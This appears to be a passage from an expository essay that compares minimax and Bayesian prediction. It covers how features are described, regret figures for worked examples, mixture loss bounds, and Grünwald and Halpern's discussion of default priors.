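A reference distribution over labels doesn't help choose how to describe the features. Suppose a classifier predicts an illness from age, gives even odds at 20, and raises the log odds by 1 between 20 and 40. If the adversary has to match averages involving age, the log odds rise linearly with age, and the probability of illness at 80 is 95%. If the adversary has to match averages involving the logarithm of age, each doubling of age adds the same amount to the log odds, and the probability at 80 is 88%. Nothing in the game favours one description over the other. Ordinary logistic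 regression has the same weakness, so this is a reason to test several sets of features rather than to prefer ordinary training.

### Putting a prior on the set

A Bayesian would avoid several of these difficulties by assigning a prior probability to each distribution in the set and predicting with the average. The prior can reflect that some distributions are more plausible than others, which the minimax predictor ignores. In the example of the faulty parts, a uniform prior over fault probabilities from 0 to 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.25. Its largest regret is 0.288 nats, compared with 0.223 for the prediction that minimises the largest regret and 0.693 for the one that minimises the worst expected loss.

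A Bayesian also has no reason to change plans. If their prior treats the two inputs alike, they predict 0.9 for $Y$ both before and after seeing $X$. Their predictions for the two inputs begin to differ as labelled examples arrive. The result about free evidence is due partly to I. J. Good, who proved that an agent with a single prior never expects to do worse by using more information.

Under log loss, a Bayesian mixture of models even has a worst-case guarantee that requires no assumption about the true distribution. The mixture gives any sequence of labels at least $w_k$ times the probability that model $k$ gives it, where $w_k$ is the model's prior weight, so its total loss exceeds model $k$'s by at most $\ln(1/w_k)$. With 100 equally weighted models, the excess is at most 4.61 nats over the whole sequence, or 0.0005 nats per label after 10,000 labels.

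The minimax and Bayesian approaches overlap. By the redundancy–capacity theorem, the predictor with the smallest worst-case regret is a Bayesian predictor with a particular prior. The pNML prediction of 0.8 after three 1s also matches the Bayesian prediction under a uniform prior. Grünwald and Halpern similarly argue, in defence of minimax methods, that minimax solutions often coincide with Bayesian ones under a maximum entropy prior, which few people would consider overly pessimistic.

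The difficulty is choosing the prior. Few people can state their beliefs about thousands of label probabilities, so most use a convenient default. Grünwald and Halpern give an example of how a default can do harm in small samples. The two labels are equally common, the input is irrelevant to the label, and the loss is 1.4 for wrongly predicting 1 and 1 for wrongly predicting 0. Always predicting 0 has an expected loss of 0.5. A Bayesian with a uniform prior and four labelled examples sees accidental patterns, predicts 1 about 35% of the time, and has an expected loss about 14% higher.

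But if the input determines the label, the same Bayesian predicts perfectly after four examples, while always predicting 0 still loses 0.5. Measured by regret, the Bayesian does about 0.07 worse in one case and 0.5 better in the other, which seems a good trade. Grünwald and Halpern also suggest a better prior for this problem, with half its weight on the possibility that the input is irrelevant.

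The minimax predictor still has one advantage over the mixture, which is that its guarantee covers every distribution in the set equally. The mixture's guarantee weakens as a model's prior weight falls and disappears if that weight is zero. For someone who can list the plausible models and roughly rank them, this advantage is probably worth less than the information in the ranking. It is worth more when one can defend only a set of limits, such as confidence intervals for a few averages.
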